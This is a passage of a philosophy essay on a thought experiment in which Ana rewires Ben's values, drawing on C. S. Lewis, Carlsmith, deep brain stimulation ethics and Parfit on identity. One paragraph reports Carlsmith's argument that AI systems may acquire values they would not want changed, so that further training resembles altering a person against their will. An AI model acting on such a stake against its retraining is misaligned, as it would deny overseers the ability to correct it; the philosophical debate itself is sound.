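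In *The Abolition of Man*, lectures from 1943 (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015), C. S. Lewis imagines something like Ana's operation on the scale of the human species. A future generation learns to make its descendants whatever it pleases through breeding, education and propaganda. A few hundred "Conditioners" then decide what billions of later people will care about, and therefore how those people will use whatever wonderful machines they have.

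Teachers have always tried to shape children, but C. S. Lewis thinks they used to be bound by the same values they taught, like old birds teaching young birds to fly. The Conditioners think of values as something to manufacture. They can't appeal to duty to decide which kind of conscience to produce, because they also have to decide whether people should keep a sense of duty. He concludes that they will just follow their strongest impulses, which will depend on things like heredity, digestion and the weather.

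Carlsmith thinks the Conditioners can still have a basis for choosing. Someone who could make everybody love rocks and suffering can use the values she already has to decide against it, because she loves joy and doesn't want a world full of suffering. This seems right, but it doesn't help Ana. On Monday night she can rely on her own values or on Ben's, but not on the ones she is about to install.

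C. S. Lewis also cares whether teachers believe what they teach. A Roman father who thinks it noble to die for his country passes on a conviction to his son, while one who merely finds it useful for sons to think so treats his son as a poultry-keeper treats birds. Ana is like the second father, because she doesn't care about grass. But a lifelong love of grass would hardly have excused the surgery. Carlsmith argues that even if some values were objectively true, that wouldn't make it acceptable to force them into people's brains, just as Christians needn't endorse inquisitions.

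Carlsmith worries that C. S. Lewis's argument condemns too many people, because if there are no objective values, it seems to make ordinary parents tyrants too, since they choose what to teach. Parents could try to influence their children only in ways the children would endorse, but that standard may be hard to apply to a small child, whom Carlsmith describes as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. Ben was already fully formed on Monday, so Ana could have asked him whether he endorsed the change.

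### Can people shaped like this be free?

C. S. Lewis calls the people whom the Conditioners shape "artefacts". Carlsmith thinks they can be as free as anyone. Suppose he can create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. Whichever he creates will get a machine that can make either paperclips or joy. He creates Bob because he knows Bob will choose joy. Bob can still think for as long as he likes, nobody threatens him, and he chooses joy because he loves it.

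Carlsmith argues that everyone's values have causes. If chance had produced someone with Bob's brain, in Bob's surroundings, we would call him free, and it is hard to see how a creator in the background could change that. There is also no fixed supply of freedom that Carlsmith uses up by choosing to create Bob. In his example, a woman who bakes a cake has still made it herself, even though her mother made her.

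He contrasts creating Bob with breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and altering her brain so that she loves joy. Ben is in Alice's position. The argument about freedom still seems to apply to Ben on Tuesday, because someone who became a grass-counter naturally could have an identical brain. Philosophers who think a value's history matters will disagree.

Settling whether Ben acts freely on Tuesday wouldn't help Ana. If he doesn't, she can't say that he freely looks after her roses. If he does, his help is his to give or withdraw, and she has still wronged the man he was on Monday.

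Carlsmith is mainly interested in AI. Developers who try to give AI systems good values sometimes say that they are creating Bob, not altering Alice. He replies that current training repeatedly adjusts the same system, which may at some point acquire values it wouldn't want anyone to change. If such systems matter morally, training them further raises the same problem as altering Alice.

### Should anyone change Ben back?

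Someone who steals a bicycle should return it as well as apologise. Ana took Ben's friendships, his boat and his concern for his sister, so repairing the wrong seems to mean giving them back. On Monday, Ben would also have begged anyone who could undo the operation to do so.

But by Tuesday Ben doesn't want his old values back, and the victim of a theft may tell the thief to keep the bicycle. To restore Ben, someone would have to alter his brain against his will, which is what Ana did wrong. The longer he lives with his new values, the more of his life he will have built on them.

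*The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes a similar conflict, in which a patient with anorexia gives valid consent to electrical stimulation of her brain. While the stimulation is on, she welcomes her new desires and wants to continue. When it stops, she is horrified and withdraws her consent. The paper argues that dismissing her withdrawal because her wish to be thin is part of her illness would need more argument, since doctors define the illness partly by that wish. It recommends that doctors consider how stable her preferences are over time, both on and off stimulation, instead of looking for a "true" self. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) develops this idea into an account of authenticity based on a person's values over time.

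Evidence from real patients is limited. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder seem to change their behaviour but not their fundamental values. It adds that if a patient's values did change, medical ethics might not settle which of the patient's conflicting decisions doctors should respect. People can also disagree about what counts as restoring someone. According to *Losing Meaning*, some patients say stimulation has returned them to an earlier, more energetic self, while their families think it has changed them.

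Ben held his old values for decades, and by Tuesday he has loved grass for only a few hours. Weighing his values by how long he has held them favours restoring him now, but it will eventually favour his love of grass, so Ana has a reason to hide what she did until then.

### The murderer on his way next door

In the murder version, restoring Ben may be justified for a different reason. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children. You have no bullets, only a dart containing a drug that will permanently make him kind. He wouldn't agree to this even on reflection. Carlsmith thinks you may fire the dart, and should choose it over a bullet if you had both. Using it is justified because the man is about to commit murder, so you couldn't use it on a woman who quietly stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden, however odd you found her values.

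So if Ben is on his way to kill his neighbours and nothing gentler will stop him, people may change him back. They could also change the values of someone who had always been murderous, so this reason doesn't depend on what Ana did.

Once Ben is in a secure cell, the neighbours are safe, so protecting them is a much weaker reason to restore him. Carlsmith points out that we imprison murderers without trying to reprogram them. But it matters here that Ana rewired Ben, because restoring him would give him back the character he had spent years forming, and he could probably leave prison. If he has already killed someone, though, he would wake up as a peaceful man who remembers doing it. He would suffer terribly, even if we told him that he was less to blame than an ordinary murderer.

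Repairing a wrong and respecting Ben's earlier wishes aren't always enough to justify restoring his old values. If Ana had made a murderous Ben peaceful, nobody should change him back, even if she had wronged him, because he would endanger his neighbours. If she owes him anything, she has to make it up to him in another way.

### The harmless version, at once and after twenty years

Suppose Ana has finished rewriting Ben's values, so that he now wants only to count grass. Ben's sister arrives while he is still asleep and can reverse the operation by pressing a button. Surely she should press it, because Ben's last known wish was to stay as he was, and he hasn't yet done anything with his new values.

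By nine o'clock he has woken up, counted the blades of grass in a square metre of lawn and told his sister to leave him alone. Ana caused this refusal, just as she caused his consent at midnight by first making him want the operation. That consent was tainted, so it didn't give Ana permission to operate, but the tainted refusal doesn't give his sister permission to operate either. Someone who thinks a clear-headed refusal always protects a person's brain will say that his sister should now go home.

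That seems too generous to Ana, who would get the result she wanted by finishing before breakfast. Ben's friends are still expecting him on Thursday, and he has built almost nothing on the new values. Pressing the button at nine is harder to defend than pressing it at three, but it is still defensible. His sister should first explain what happened and try to get him to agree.

Applying this reasoning too freely would be dangerous. In the 1970s, some American parents hired "deprogrammers" to seize their adult children from new religious groups and hold them until they gave up their beliefs. The parents thought they were rescuing victims of brainwashing, but many of the children had joined much as people join any church. Anyone who wants to restore Ben by force needs good evidence that someone rewired him and good evidence of what he cared about before.

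Ana shouldn't be the one to decide. Earl cites the jurist William Blackstone's example of a law that lets a man judge every case that arises in his manor. Blackstone thought the law wouldn't cover a case in which the man himself was a party.

Suppose nobody finds out for twenty years. Ben has married a woman he met in the park, and they have a daughter. If he learns the truth and wants his old values back, Ana should pay for whatever help he needs. If he doesn't, restoring him by force would do to his wife and daughter what Ana did to his sister and friends. It also wouldn't return much of what he lost. The boat has rotted and the friends have moved away, so he would miss people who are no longer there and stop loving the family he has now.

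Ana still owes him something. She can't measure what she owes by how upset he is, since he may not be upset. She should at least tell him the truth, because he can't decide what to ask for until he knows it. She could also pay him compensation, which he can spend on something he now cares about. His sister has a separate complaint, because she has been without her brother for twenty years and has been unhappy about it throughout.

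### What if Ben didn't survive?

All this assumes that the man in the park is Ben. If personal identity consists in being the same living human animal, he is Ben whatever Ana does to his values. On Parfit's account, whether he is Ben depends on how many psychological connections remain. According to *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, people cease to exist on this account only if the number of direct connections falls below half the number that hold over an ordinary day in nearly everyone's life.

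Suppose an ordinary day leaves 1,000 connections in place, and Ben survives the night as long as at least 500 remain. If Ana changes what he cares about but leaves his memories, language and skills alone, perhaps 800 remain. His sister may say that he isn't the same person, but she probably means that he has lost what made him who he was. Ben must still exist to suffer that loss, which can be terrible for him.

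But suppose that Ana erased nearly everything and that Parfit's account is correct. Then she killed Ben on Monday night, and somebody else, Hugh, woke up in his bed. Nobody has rewritten Hugh's values, since he never had any others. He is in the position of Carlsmith's Bob, so the argument about Bob's freedom applies directly to him.

Changing Hugh back would then kill him to produce a man like Ben, so it would no longer repair a wrong done to him. Perhaps that man would be Ben, as a clock is the same clock after being taken apart and reassembled. But we would still be ending Hugh's life to recover Ben's, and Hugh has done nothing to deserve that. If Hugh wants to murder the neighbours, they may defend themselves as they could against anyone else, but nobody could claim that rewiring him would give him back his own character.

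If Ben wrote a note on Monday saying "change me back, whatever I say", that note has no authority over Hugh. Ben's boat presumably goes to his sister. Ana brought Hugh into the world with no friends, money or past, so she owes him much of what parents owe a child. She also has to answer to Ben's sister for Ben's death, even if Hugh is perfectly happy.
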